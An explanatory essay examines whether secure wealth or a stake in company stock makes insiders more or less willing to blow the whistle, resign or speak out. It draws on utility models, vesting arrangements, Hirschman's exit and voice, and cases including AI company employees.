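# Whether personal wealth makes insiders more willing to blow the whistle or speak out

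## Whistleblowing, voice and the kinds of wealth insiders hold

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by an insider, meaning a current or former member of an organization who knows things about it that outsiders do not. Many people who notice wrongdoing at work never report it, and researchers have long tried to find out why others do. Wealth is an obvious candidate, because an employee who could live for years without a salary has less to fear from dismissal than one without savings, who may lose her home along with her job. By this reasoning, wealthier insiders should be more willing to speak out.

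Employees of technology companies often become rich by owning part of their employer, so criticizing the company may shrink the wealth they would live on if they were dismissed. The AI company Anthropic, for example, listed on the stock market in November 2026, and Palazzolo (*Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*) expected the listing to make many of its staff millionaires. Whether such people become more or less outspoken may depend on how much of the money they can keep regardless of what they say.

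### Whistleblowing, voice, silence and exit

The usual academic definition comes from *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985): whistleblowing occurs when current or former members of an organization disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to act. The whistleblower must lack the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who cancels a dangerous project does not qualify. An internal auditor whose job is to report fraud does, and so does someone who stays anonymous. *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* (Bergemann and Aven, 2023) points out that telling a friend who has no power to investigate is not whistleblowing. The conduct need not be criminal, and the paper includes bullying and arbitrary firing.

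"Illegitimate" is the hardest word in the definition to apply. Near and Miceli exclude employees who only suggest improvements to something the employer has every right to do. De Maria's *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* (2008) likewise treats protest as separate from whistleblowing, though both can take place inside or outside the organization. Warnings from AI researchers often fall near this line, because they concern a danger that may arise from their company's lawful and openly declared business. A definition that includes danger as well as wrongdoing covers them. The law is often narrower. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum protections for whistleblowers, covers breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, but not dangers that involve no such breach.

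Voice is a broader term than whistleblowing. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) defines voice as trying to improve an unsatisfactory relationship through communication, and exit as withdrawing from it. For an employee, voice ranges from a private objection to a public letter, and exit means leaving the organization. Resigning in public combines the two.

There is evidence that silence, meaning withholding a concern one could have raised, is more than the absence of voice. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, a summary of a review by the organizational psychologist Elizabeth Morrison, describes work by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, who combined a meta-analysis with a six-month panel study. They found that voice depended most on whether people thought speaking would have an impact, and silence most on whether they felt safe. If so, savings might remove a reason for silence without giving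 people a reason to speak. These results may not carry over to whistleblowing, because Morrison's definition of voice excludes disclosures to outsiders and the standard questionnaires do not cover misconduct.

Retaliation is harm that someone suffers for speaking out. The EU directive lists examples including dismissal, demotion, lower wages, a bad reference, ostracism, damage to reputation, industry-wide blacklisting and psychiatric referral. Savings replace lost wages quite well, but they help much less when a person's friends stop answering her messages or she cannot work in her field again.

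### Forms of dissent, from least to most exposed

How much an insider risks depends on whom she tells and whether her name is attached.

| Form of dissent | Who hears it | Typical exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Private objection | A manager or close colleagues | A cooler relationship, perhaps a slower promotion |
| Internal report | Compliance staff, senior management or the board | The employer usually learns who complained; outsiders do not |
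| Report to a regulator | A public authority | The authority may keep the name confidential, but colleagues can guess |
| Signed letter | Colleagues, often also the public | A name on record, shared with the other signatories |
| Public resignation | Anyone | A name on record alone, and the job is gone |
| Disclosure to the press | Anyone | As above if the source is named, with a greater risk of lawsuits over confidential material |

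The order is only approximate. A leak that nobody traces does the leaker no harm, whereas an internal complaint to the wrong superior can end a career. Insiders also move up the scale as earlier attempts fail. De Maria describes Susan Ray, who reported inside a Canadian hospital that a nurse was treating psychologically disturbed patients inappropriately. When that failed, she took the case to the province's nursing regulator and angered her colleagues. Bergemann and Aven note that the great majority of reports stay internal, and that people who go to outside authorities have generally reported internally first.

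The EU whistleblower directive sets extra conditions for protecting insiders who go public. It protects an insider who reasonably believes her information about a breach is true, whether she reports it internally or goes straight to an authority. If she goes public, it protects her only if an authority has already received her report and not taken appropriate action in time, she has reason to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success. The directive also allows separate national rules on disclosures to the press.

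These differences limit what any one finding can establish. For example, evidence that savings make people more willing to complain to the compliance office would not show that savings make them more willing to sign an open letter.

### How employees come to own shares

Many technology companies pay staff partly in shares or in rights to shares. A stock option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a contractual right to receive shares in the future. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that an RSU holder is not yet a stockholder on the day of the grant.

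In either case the employee normally has to earn the award by staying. The award becomes hers on a schedule called vesting, and if she leaves partway she normally loses the rest. Another law firm, DLA Piper, describes the standard arrangement as monthly vesting over four years with a one-year "cliff", before which nothing vests. Holloway's *Vesting and Cliffs* explains that someone who leaves after 11 months gets nothing. A quarter of the award vests at 12 months, and another forty-eighth, or about 2 percent, vests each month after that.

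Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because there is no public market for them. Employees often have to wait for a tender offer, an organized sale in which they may sell some of their shares. The buyer can be the company or outside investors, according to Carta's *A founder’s guide to the tender offer*, and the sellers typically include former as well as current employees. Carlton Fields' *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program* describes such sales as increasingly a regular part of how private companies pay people. But each sale needs board approval, and companies often set their own rules on who may take part, which gives an employer some leverage over former employees.

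A stock market listing creates a public market for a company's shares, though staff usually have to wait before they can sell. Under a lock-up, insiders agree not to sell some or all of their shares for a set period after the listing, most often 180 days. The price may drop as the end of the lock-up approaches, because buyers expect many insiders to sell.

LexisNexis' *You Can Keep that RSU if You Leave* (2025) explains that some awards let the company claw back even vested shares if the employee breaks a restriction in the contract, for instance by disclosing confidential information. Such a clause is directly relevant to whistleblowing, which can involve disclosing that kind of information.

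### Secure wealth and the stake at risk

Secure wealth is what an insider keeps no matter what her employer does, mainly cash and diversified savings. The stake at risk is what she could lose by speaking out, including unvested shares, future pay and the value of shares she has not sold.

Ana, a hypothetical engineer, joined a private AI company 30 months ago with a grant of 48,000 shares, vesting evenly over 48 months. Investors now pay $100 a share. Of her 30,000 vested shares, she sold 10,000 in a tender offer for $1 million and had $600,000 left after tax.

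| What Ana has | Value | Can she lose it by speaking? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $50,000 | No |
| Index funds bought with the tender money | $600,000 | No, apart from ordinary market risk |
| 20,000 vested shares, not yet sold | $2,000,000 | Possibly, through a lower price, exclusion from the next tender offer or a clawback |
| 18,000 unvested shares | $1,800,000 | Yes, if the company dismisses her |
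| Next year's salary | $300,000 | Yes, until she finds other work |

Leaving salary aside, Ana is worth $4.45 million on paper. Her secure wealth is $650,000, and her stake at risk is as much as $4.1 million. (A lawsuit could eat into the savings too, so the boundary is not perfectly sharp.)

If the share price doubles, Ana's shares rise in value from $3.8 million to $7.6 million, but her secure wealth stays the same because she could still lose the entire gain. If instead the price stays at $100, the company goes public and she sells her 20,000 vested shares after the lock-up ends, tax leaves her somewhat poorer, but much more of her money is beyond the company's reach. Anyone who asks whether wealth makes people outspoken therefore has to say whether they mean total wealth or secure wealth.

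Quitting and speaking out also expose Ana to different losses. If she resigns silently, she gives up her salary and the $1.8 million in unvested shares. After that, criticizing the company risks only her $2 million of vested shares and her reputation among future employers. A big unvested grant may therefore keep her in her job but have little influence on what she says after she leaves.

### Three hypotheses

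Near and Miceli based much of their theory on the sociologist Richard Emerson's idea that power is the inverse of dependence. Employees who rely less on their employer should be readier to challenge it, so whistleblowing should be more common among people with good job prospects elsewhere or support from family and friends. Near and Miceli offered this as a proposition to test, when there was little data. Secure wealth fits the argument well because, like a second income in the family, it makes employees less dependent on their employer.

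The same article also offers some support for the opposite view, that wealth can make insiders less willing to speak out. Long-serving employees have put years into the organization and may fear losing those "investments". Near and Miceli add that an employee who gets more from her employer than she thinks she deserves, or than she believes anyone else would pay, can come to feel that she owes it something and has few alternatives. A valuable grant of unvested shares could easily have that effect. On this view, an insider becomes more cautious as the amount she could lose grows, even if she could live comfortably without it.

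Both can be true, because they concern different parts of a person's holdings. More secure wealth may make insiders more willing to speak out, while a larger stake in the company may make them less willing, and a successful company tends to give its staff some of each. Finding out which effect is stronger requires a formal model of the decision, and then measurement.

*Money matters little* compared with conviction and loyalty. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency, which drew about 7,800 responses from government employees. About 80 percent ranked the prospect that something would be done among the two most important factors that would encourage them to report wrongdoing. About 40 percent chose protection from retaliation. People may misjudge their own motives, and because civil servants do not own stock in their agencies, the survey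 cannot be used to judge the effect of owning shares. It does suggest that many insiders first want to know whether speaking up will achieve anything, and being wealthy does not help them know that.

Loyalty can make insiders more or less willing to report wrongdoing. Most of the corporate whistleblowers in case studies that Near and Miceli discuss considered themselves very loyal employees. They went outside the company only after they had tried to alert management and been rebuffed and punished. Using a survey of 42,020 US federal employees, Bergemann and Aven found that members of close-knit work groups were less willing to report a fellow member and more willing to report someone outside the group.

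A recent resignation shows how hard it is to distinguish between the hypotheses using a single case. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been there for four months, two months short of when shares vest, and that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His case could mean that people speak out when they hold no stake, but it could equally mean that the prospect of a stake was not enough to keep a man with strong convictions. Fortune (2026) reported that two colleagues, including Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, then publicly confirmed some of his claims while they still had jobs at the company to lose.

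### What different kinds of study can show

Economic theory can show which way an effect should run under stated assumptions, but not how large it is. Field data on actual reports capture real decisions with real consequences, but rich employees differ from poor ones in rank and in what they get to see, so a correlation with wealth may have other causes. Company records can link stock grants to later whistleblowing, but companies choose who gets the grants, and nobody records the reports people decided not to make. Experiments can establish cause because the researcher can assign the stakes at random, but usually only for small sums and invented wrongdoing. Lotteries hand out large amounts of secure wealth by chance, but few winners know a secret about their employer, so lottery studies mostly measure related behavior such as quitting or political activity. Surveys reach many people cheaply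 but often record what they say they would do. Bergemann and Aven guarded against this by comparing stated intentions with respondents' accounts of past behavior and then running a separate experiment with invented scenarios. Case histories give the order of events and the reasons people offered, but they come almost entirely from people who spoke and rarely include wealthy insiders who saw the same things and kept quiet.

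## What economic theory predicts when an employee becomes richer

An economist would treat speaking out as a choice between two gambles. A simple version uses four quantities. W is the insider's secure wealth, S is her stake at risk, and p is the chance that speaking out brings retaliation that makes her lose the whole stake. B is the value she puts on speaking out, whether because it may prevent harm or because silence would trouble her conscience. A utility function, u, measures how much a given amount of money matters to her.

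If she keeps quiet, she has u(W + S). If she speaks, she gains B, keeps everything with probability 1 − p and falls back to W with probability p. Speaking is the better choice when B + (1 − p) × u(W + S) + p × u(W) exceeds u(W + S), which simplifies to:

B > p × [u(W + S) − u(W)]

The right-hand side is the expected loss from speaking. If B and p do not change with wealth, the effect of getting richer depends only on the shape of u.

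Economists who model whistleblowing often make u a straight line, so that an extra dollar matters equally to everyone. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot and Mungan, 2024) assumes that employees are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome. An employee reports a crime whenever the government's reward is larger than his personal cost of reporting. When u is a straight line, u(W + S) − u(W) is S, and W drops out. Someone with no savings and someone with $20 million would respond identically to a threat of losing $2 million. This simplification does little harm in a paper about how large rewards should be, but it rules out any effect of wealth by assumption.

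### Diminishing marginal utility and the ratio of stake to savings

Most people would expect the two employees to respond differently. A person's first $50,000 pays for food and rent, while an extra $50,000 changes almost nothing for someone with $20 million. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility and often represent it with the natural logarithm, ln. With this function, every doubling of wealth adds the same utility, so going from $1 million to $2 million adds as much as going from $20 million to $40 million. The term in brackets becomes ln(W + S) − ln(W), which equals ln(1 + S/W).

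Three hypothetical insiders show what follows.

| Insider | Secure wealth (W) | Stake at risk (S) | S/W | Utility lost if retaliation comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | $1 million | $2 million | 2 | ln 3, about 1.10 |
| Carla | $20 million | $2 million | 0.1 | ln 1.1, about 0.10 |
| Dev | $20 million | $40 million | 2 | ln 3, about 1.10 |

The units are useful only for comparison. If the chance of retaliation is 50%, Ben speaks only if B is above 0.55, while 0.05 is enough for Carla. Dev is the richest of the three but needs the same 0.55 as Ben. Under this utility function, the utility lost to retaliation depends on the ratio of stake to secure wealth, and total wealth has no separate effect.

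Ana, the engineer with $650,000 in secure wealth and up to $4.1 million at stake, would lose about 1.99. If the share price doubles, her stake rises to $7.9 million and her loss to 2.58, which gives her more reason to keep quiet. If she instead sells her vested shares after a listing, taxed at the same rate as in the tender offer, she has about $1.85 million secure and $2.1 million at stake, and her loss falls to about 0.76.

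The value of p is hard to estimate. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined well-known cases from 1978 to 2020 and found retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of them. Unjust dismissal, which is closer to what p means in the model, occurred in 20 to 30 percent. At a p of 0.25, Ben would speak if B were above about 0.27. But the sample includes only people who spoke, and insiders who expected the worst treatment may have stayed silent. The value of p may also fall with wealth, because an employer might hesitate to fight someone who can pay lawyers for years.

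### More and less aversion to risk

Logarithmic utility belongs to a family of functions in which one number, relative risk aversion (γ), determines how quickly extra money adds less utility as wealth grows. The utility of wealth x is x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ). This is a straight line when γ is 0 and behaves like the logarithm as γ approaches 1. The table shows how much utility Carla and Dev would lose through retaliation at each value of γ, as a multiple of Ben's loss.

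| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight line) | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

Carla has less to fear than Ben at every level of risk aversion above zero. The model's most dependable prediction is that an employee who gains secure wealth while the stake stays fixed has less to fear from speaking out.

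Multiplying savings and stake by 20 makes Dev more cautious than Ben if γ is below 1 and bolder if γ is above 1. When γ is 2, someone with $20 million in the bank would lose at most 0.05 units of utility, however large her stake, compared with 0.67 for Ben, so no grant of shares could make her as cautious as he is.

Estimates of γ fall on both sides of the point where the prediction for Dev reverses, but more lie above it. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies in *Relative Risk Aversion*. After correcting for publication bias, journals' tendency to favor some results over others, they found a mean of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. British officials also use γ to decide how much weight to give benefits to future, richer generations. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0, though it cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5.

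These figures may not carry over to people with tens of millions of dollars. In *Wealth Fluctuations and Risk Preferences*, Meeuwis (2020) used the portfolios and incomes of millions of American retirement investors and found that risk aversion declines as total wealth rises. If so, extra money loses its value more slowly at high levels of wealth than a constant γ implies, and a $40 million stake would matter more to Dev than the lower rows of the table suggest. It would also matter more if he already thinks of the shares as his, because of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

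### When criticism lowers the share price

A shareholder can lose money by criticizing her employer even if nobody retaliates. Share prices often tumble when a company faces accusations of deceiving investors, as Fortune (2017) noted. If D is the fall in the value of her holding, the condition for speaking becomes:

B > p × [u(W + S) − u(W)] + (1 − p) × [u(W + S) − u(W + S − D)]

The second term is what she loses if her employer doesn't retaliate. Suppose Ben's and Dev's stakes consist entirely of shares and the price falls by 10 percent. Under logarithmic utility, each of them loses about 0.07 in utility, equivalent to a 6 percent chance of losing the whole stake. If the price halves, the loss is 0.41, equivalent to a 37 percent chance. So a modest fall adds little to the fear of dismissal. But anonymity and legal protection, which reduce the danger of retaliation, don't protect the value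 of her shares.

Friebel and Guriev (2004), in *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms*, built a model in which managers use this effect to keep insiders quiet. A chief executive who can soon sell some of his shares inflates the company's earnings, and outside investors believe him. The manager of a division that has produced nothing can prove that the reported total is false. She threatens to tell the market, and he pays her part of what he stands to gain. He can also secure her silence in advance with a bonus tied to the short-term share price, because she would then lose money too if she revealed the truth. Friebel and Guriev suggest this as one reason companies give stock to middle and junior managers.

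In their model, the bribe grows with the number of shares the chief executive can sell early and shrinks with the number he must hold until the truth comes out. The same reasoning should apply to an insider's own shares. Staying silent protects her money until she sells, so it helps her much more if she can sell before outsiders learn of a problem than if she has to hold the shares for years and expects the problem to surface anyway.

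Friebel and Guriev illustrate the argument with Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. They write that the few attempts to blow the whistle came from people who had missed out on the stock option boom. Sherron Watkins, a vice president, sent the chairman a memo asking whether employees who had not become rich could afford to stay. The case fits the theory only loosely, because her memo did not reach the public before the collapse.

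Owning shares can also give employees a reason to report. Hannes argues in *Reverse monitoring* that companies grant stock options so that staff will watch one another. An ordinary Microsoft engineer can do little to raise the share price by working harder, but she may notice a colleague leaking source code. Reporting him protects the value of her options. The argument covers harm to the company. When the company profits from the wrongdoing, at least until someone finds out, the same options give her a reason to keep quiet. A large stake could therefore make an employee quicker to raise some problems internally and slower to raise others in public.

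In Banerjee, Hu and Kim's (2024) model in *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication*, a government reward encourages an employee to work harder to make a leak more precise. Tying her pay to the share price would not change how hard she works, because a more precise leak does not lower the price on average. A financial stake in the share price can discourage disclosure when it would bring bad news that investors had not already allowed for.

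Employers partly control how large a stake an insider has in the company. A company that fears its staff have become too independent can offer them new unvested grants. It can also be more selective in hiring. De Mot and Mungan show that a law-breaking employer would turn away a productive applicant if the expected penalty from his blowing the whistle exceeded the profit he would bring in. They acknowledge that direct evidence of such hiring is hard to find, because managers have reason to hide it.

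### Costs and motives that wealth may not change

The model so far includes only financial losses. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017) lists social ostracism and damage to physical or mental health among the personal harms of whistleblowing. Suppose retaliation causes every insider 0.5 units of such harm, which money cannot undo. Under logarithmic utility, Ben's total loss is then 1.60 and Carla's is 0.60. Carla's extra savings make her financial loss more than 90 percent smaller than Ben's, but her total loss only 63 percent smaller. Making her a billionaire would reduce her total loss by only about another 0.10.

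Such social costs seem to be common. Beri and Baker found that social pressures discouraged 47 to 77 percent of the whistleblowers in their sample, roughly as many as fear of retaliation did. They expect social costs to be high in AI because the industry is relatively tight-knit.

The model also treats B as fixed, although getting rich may change it. *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) compares psychological theories of why employees report, such as to clear their conscience, to benefit society or to hurt their employer. Someone who has made a fortune at a company probably has less of a grudge against it. Her conscience might trouble her more if she feels she profited from the harm, or less if success has convinced her that the company is a good one. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) represents conscience as a discomfort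 that employees feel when misconduct goes undetected, and under that assumption the discomfort doesn't necessarily shrink as savings grow.

Generous pay can also create goodwill. Stikeleather's *The Economic and Behavioral Effects of Offering Financial Rewards for Internal Whistle-Blowing* (2013) draws on research showing that workers paid more than the market wage often want to do something for their employer in return, which can include reporting a colleague who steals. When the employer is the wrongdoer, the same gratitude would presumably lower B, as Near and Miceli suspected of employees who feel overpaid. In Stikeleather's experiment, offering workers an explicit reward for reporting theft produced more reports but weakened their non-financial motivation to report. The experiment tested rewards rather than wealth, but it shows that money can change B as well as the cost of speaking.

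Scarce skills complicate the comparison between rich and poor insiders. A researcher whom several companies would hire would go only a few weeks without a salary if she were fired, whatever her savings, and her employer may be more reluctant to fire her. People with scarce skills also tend to earn a lot, so if wealthy insiders are more outspoken, the reason may be their skills rather than their wealth.

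Skill can also make an employee less willing to speak out. Mechtenberg and colleagues assume that an employer would like to dismiss unproductive workers in any case but would dismiss productive ones only for blowing the whistle, so it is the productive workers who could lose their jobs by speaking. If the law protects anyone who files a report, unproductive workers have a reason to file unfounded ones. However, the model omits outside job offers, which are what make a scarce skill valuable to a potential critic.

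### Waiting for someone else to speak

Wrongdoing often has several witnesses. If an insider mainly wants it to become known, her best outcome is for a colleague to take the risk of reporting it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each of n witnesses values disclosure at B and would bear an expected loss C, smaller than B, by making it. A lone witness would always speak. With more witnesses, there is an equilibrium (a pattern of behavior that nobody gains by leaving alone) in which each stays silent with probability (C/B)^(1/(n − 1)). They all stay silent with probability (C/B)^(n/(n − 1)). If C is a quarter of B, that is about 6 percent for two witnesses and 21 percent for ten.

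Wealth makes disclosure more likely here if it reduces what every witness stands to lose by speaking (C). With C at a tenth of B, the chance that all ten stay silent falls to about 8 percent. Making only one witness rich has a less certain effect. Her colleagues may expect her to speak because she has the least to lose, but in another equilibrium a poorer colleague speaks and she waits. Waiting for others is much less of a problem when witnesses feel personally obliged to speak, because another person's disclosure doesn't relieve them of that obligation.

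A reward for the first report could make employees who would otherwise wait compete to report first. Depoorter and De Mot (2004) argue in *Whistle Blowing* that stigma and lost job opportunities would still deter people from reporting.

Sometimes each insider waits because speaking alone would achieve nothing. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models colleagues in Britain's National Health Service who must decide whether to back a report that someone else has made. Management accepts the report only if a large enough share of them, s, supports it. Each colleague gives support if the problem looks serious enough to her, and the level of seriousness she requires is:

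[k + h + s/(1 − s) × Δ] / b

Here k is the direct cost of giving support, and h is the harm she may suffer because testifying exposes her own conduct to investigators. If management rejects the report, Δ is how much better off she is for having withheld support. If management accepts it, b is the credit she earns, per unit of the problem's seriousness, for having backed it. If management needs to see support from 20 percent of colleagues, Δ is multiplied by 0.25. If it needs 80 percent, Δ is multiplied by 4, and people will come forward only if the problem is very serious.

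Ercole finds that protecting the whistleblower's job can produce more reports without making management more likely to accept them, because it leaves colleagues' risks unchanged. The whistleblower's savings should have the same limitation. Secure wealth across the staff might do more, since people who no longer need a promotion gain less by siding with management. But it would not remove their fear of what an investigation might reveal about them.

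## Leaving or speaking: what cheap exit does to dissent

In the models so far, a worried insider either speaks or keeps quiet. She can also leave, and savings make that easier too. The economist Albert Hirschman examined how leaving and speaking affect each other in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The book grew out of his attempt to explain why Nigeria's railways kept performing badly even though trucks competed with them for freight. Hirschman concluded that the customers who would have complained most loudly had switched to trucks, while public money covered the lost revenue, so managers had little to fear from either departures or complaints. He expected that when public schools decline, the parents who care most about quality will similarly be the first to pay for private ones, and the public schools will lose the people most likely to fight for improvement.

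A company can lose its critics the same way. If the staff who worry most about a problem can easily find other work, they may leave instead of objecting, and the company may seem harmonious because they have gone.

But Hirschman also argued that the possibility of exit strengthens voice. A manager has more reason to listen to an engineer who might resign than to one with nowhere else to go. Officials seldom make this threat openly, according to Brown University's *Beyond "Obey or Resign"*, which cites a Reagan administration dispute over lie detector tests as a prominent exception. Secretary of State George Shultz said he would leave if the government stopped trusting him, and the White House backed down.

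In Hirschman's account, loyalty delays exit. A loyal member stays for a while after she could have left and tries to put things right.

### Savings lower two prices

Savings make losing a job easier to bear. They usually make resigning easier by more than they make speaking out easier, because an employee is certain to lose her job if she resigns but might keep it if she speaks out.

Suppose that losing her job, whether she quits or is dismissed, would lower an employee's utility by 10 units if she has no savings and by 4 if she does. If speaking out carries a 25 percent chance of dismissal, savings reduce its expected loss from 2.5 units to 1. The table applies these losses to two hypothetical employees, Ella and Femi, who attach different values to leaving and speaking out. Staying silent counts as zero.

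| Employee | Value of leaving | Value of speaking | Without savings | With savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 4 | 2 | Leaving −6, speaking −0.5: she stays silent | Leaving 0, speaking +1: she speaks |
| Femi | 7 | 3 | Leaving −3, speaking +0.5: he speaks | Leaving +3, speaking +2: he leaves |

Savings free Ella to speak. Femi would have spoken without savings, but with them he resigns instead. Secure wealth still makes speaking less frightening, as in the earlier model, but it doesn't always lead to more criticism from inside once leaving is an option.

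An insider who quits usually forfeits her unvested shares, while one who speaks out only risks losing them. A large grant can therefore discourage a critic from leaving more than it discourages her from objecting.

### Gehlbach's model

*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) turns Hirschman's argument into a game between an organization's leaders and its members. The leaders choose a policy x between 0 and 1, which is worth x to the members and 1 − x to themselves. If the members leave, they get qC and the leaders get qL. Because qC and qL add up to less than 1, both sides always prefer some policy to a departure.

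Before the leaders choose, the members can pay a cost w to organize, which is what voice means in this model. If they don't, the leaders offer just enough to keep them, so x = qC. If they do, the two sides bargain and split the gain from staying together equally, which gives x = (1 + qC − qL)/2. Organizing is worthwhile when:

w < (1 − qC − qL)/2

Suppose qC and qL are both 0.2. Silent members get 0.2 and organized members get 0.5, so members organize if it costs them less than the 0.3 they gain. Now suppose better outside offers raise qC to 0.4. Members who have already organized now get 0.6, so easier exit has strengthened their voice. But silent members now get 0.4 without organizing, so the gain from organizing falls to 0.2. A group facing a cost of 0.25 would have organized before but no longer does.

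Wealth would raise qC and lower w. In this model, it makes voice more likely only if w falls by more than half the rise in qC. If savings matter only because they soften the loss of a job, this happens only when speaking out carries a more than 50 percent chance of dismissal. Beri and Baker found a much lower dismissal rate, 20 to 30 percent, among well-known whistleblowers. However, the members in Gehlbach's model are bargaining for better treatment, which leaders can grant in advance to keep them quiet. Leaders would find it harder to satisfy an insider who wants the public to learn of a danger.

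Members also have less reason to organize when their leaving would hardly hurt the leaders (a high qL), because they can then expect little from bargaining. Gehlbach cites Russian workers in the 1990s who quietly put up with long wage delays. Many worked for the dominant local employer, which had little to fear from their leaving. By the same reasoning, staff who would be hard to replace have more reason to organize.

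The model includes two kinds of loyalty. The first makes leaving painful, which encourages members to speak up but leaves them worse off, because leaders can concede less to people who are reluctant to go. The second makes speaking easier. Unvested shares resemble the first kind, except that they also make speaking riskier.

Leaders in the model always gain by making it harder for members to speak out. Making it easier to leave helps leaders in one way, because members become less likely to organize, but it also forces leaders to treat them better. East Germany's government encouraged some of its loudest opponents to emigrate while it suppressed dissent at home. In 1989, though, mass protests grew as tens of thousands of people left through Hungary. Gehlbach suggests that protest had come to seem less dangerous, and that those who stayed may have learned from the departures how weak the state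 was and how many of their neighbors were unhappy. His basic model leaves out this effect because everyone in it already knows what everyone else wants. In a company, a wave of resignations could likewise embolden the staff who remain.

Political scientists still disagree about whether easy exit gives people power. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* argues that people stay loyal because they are powerless to do anything else. Schoppa objects in *Taking Voice Seriously* that such theories overlook how limited chances to leave can push people into collective action.

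### Tests on employees

Psychologists added a fourth response, neglect, which means letting one's work slide. *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988) reports three studies of how people respond when their job satisfaction declines. Greater satisfaction before the decline and larger investments in the job encouraged voice and loyalty and discouraged exit and neglect. Better alternatives to the job encouraged both exit and voice and discouraged loyalty.

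The finding on alternatives fits Near and Miceli's view that employees who depend less on their employer are more willing to challenge it. It counts against the simplest reading of Gehlbach's model, in which better alternatives make members less likely to start speaking out. One explanation is that good alternatives reduce the fear of dismissal as well as making it easier to leave.

The finding on investments fits poorly with the theory that a stake in the company silences people. Rusbult and Lowery, in *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, found the same pattern in a 1979 survey of US federal employees: those with more invested in their jobs tended more toward voice and less toward exit. Someone with years of service has a reason to try to improve the job rather than leave it, and an unvested grant may have a similar effect. But these studies concern job dissatisfaction, and a public accusation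 might threaten the share price in a way that asking a supervisor for better hours doesn't.

Voice has also proved hard to predict. Saunders and colleagues (1992) reported that research had generally supported Hirschman's model, but least strongly for employee voice. They cited Withey and Cooper (1989), who blamed loose definitions of voice and pointed out that a person deciding whether to speak has to guess how someone else will respond. An employee can predict what will happen if she resigns much better than she can predict what her manager will do with a complaint.

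Evidence on employees who own their company is more limited. *Absenteeism When Workers Have a Voice* examined 112 workers at an employee-owned organization, using Hirschman's idea that loyal workers who can complain will keep coming to work even when they are unhappy. Absence depended mainly on organizational and financial commitment, and job satisfaction didn't predict it. The study measured attendance, so it provides little evidence on whether the owners among these workers spoke up.

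### When leaving is no escape

A customer who switches brands no longer has to use the product she disliked. Hirschman pointed out that people cannot escape the effects of public goods and public harms in the same way. Parents who move their child to a private school, for example, still live in a community that the public schools help to shape.

A member who will still be affected by what the organization does after she leaves has to consider how it will behave without her. If her departure would make it worse, she has a reason to stay and object even when leaving would be easy. She also has a reason to keep criticizing it if she does leave, rather than go quietly. Hirschman described this as a choice between voice from within and voice from outside.

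Wealth lets people escape some public harms. A rich engineer can move away from a river that her employer pollutes, but not from a danger that would reach everyone, such as the one Jacob Coxon warned of when he left Anthropic. Quitting over such a danger would end her part in it, which may matter a great deal to her conscience, but it wouldn't make her safer.

### Officials who stay and soften their objections

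The same reasoning can keep people in their jobs too long. Hirschman observed that the more dangerous a government's policy becomes, the more an official can persuade himself that it needs a moderating influence, so he never finds the right moment to resign. Hirschman saw some value in having such people inside the government during a crisis, but he worried that dissenters lose influence once their colleagues know what they will say.

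His example was the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued early and repeatedly against escalation. James Thomson, a former official quoted in a Foreign Service Journal article (1975), recalled that the administration "warmly institutionalized" Ball as its in-house devil's advocate. Ball made his case from time to time and felt he had fought for what was right, the others felt they had listened fairly, and the escalation went on. Martin Herz, who wrote the article, thought Ball had also softened his arguments in order to stay, for instance by speaking of "probing the possibilities" of a deal with the Viet Cong without accepting what that implied.

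Ball's own, more ordinary explanation was that his main responsibility was Western Europe and that Vietnam took up perhaps 5 percent of his time. An AI researcher who objects to one of her company's projects while working on another could give much the same explanation.

Staying can also change what a person is willing to accept. Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026) acknowledges that an official who stays can demand written orders, involve inspectors and build coalitions, but argues that repeated small compromises wear down the will to refuse. Savings make it easier to leave before that happens, but they do little for someone who no longer notices how much she has conceded.

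### Resignation in protest

An insider can object internally, leave silently, or leave and criticize the company publicly. For an employee with shares, these options differ in what she risks and in what outsiders learn.

| Course | What it costs her | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Staying to object | Nothing for certain, but she may lose her job, unvested shares or chances of promotion | Usually nothing, unless the dispute becomes public |
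| Silent exit | Her salary and unvested shares; she normally keeps her vested shares and her former employer's goodwill | That she left, but not why |
| Exit with public criticism | The same salary and unvested shares, plus a risk to her vested shares, her reputation with employers and possibly her savings if the company sues | Her reasons, and that she was willing to take these risks to give them |

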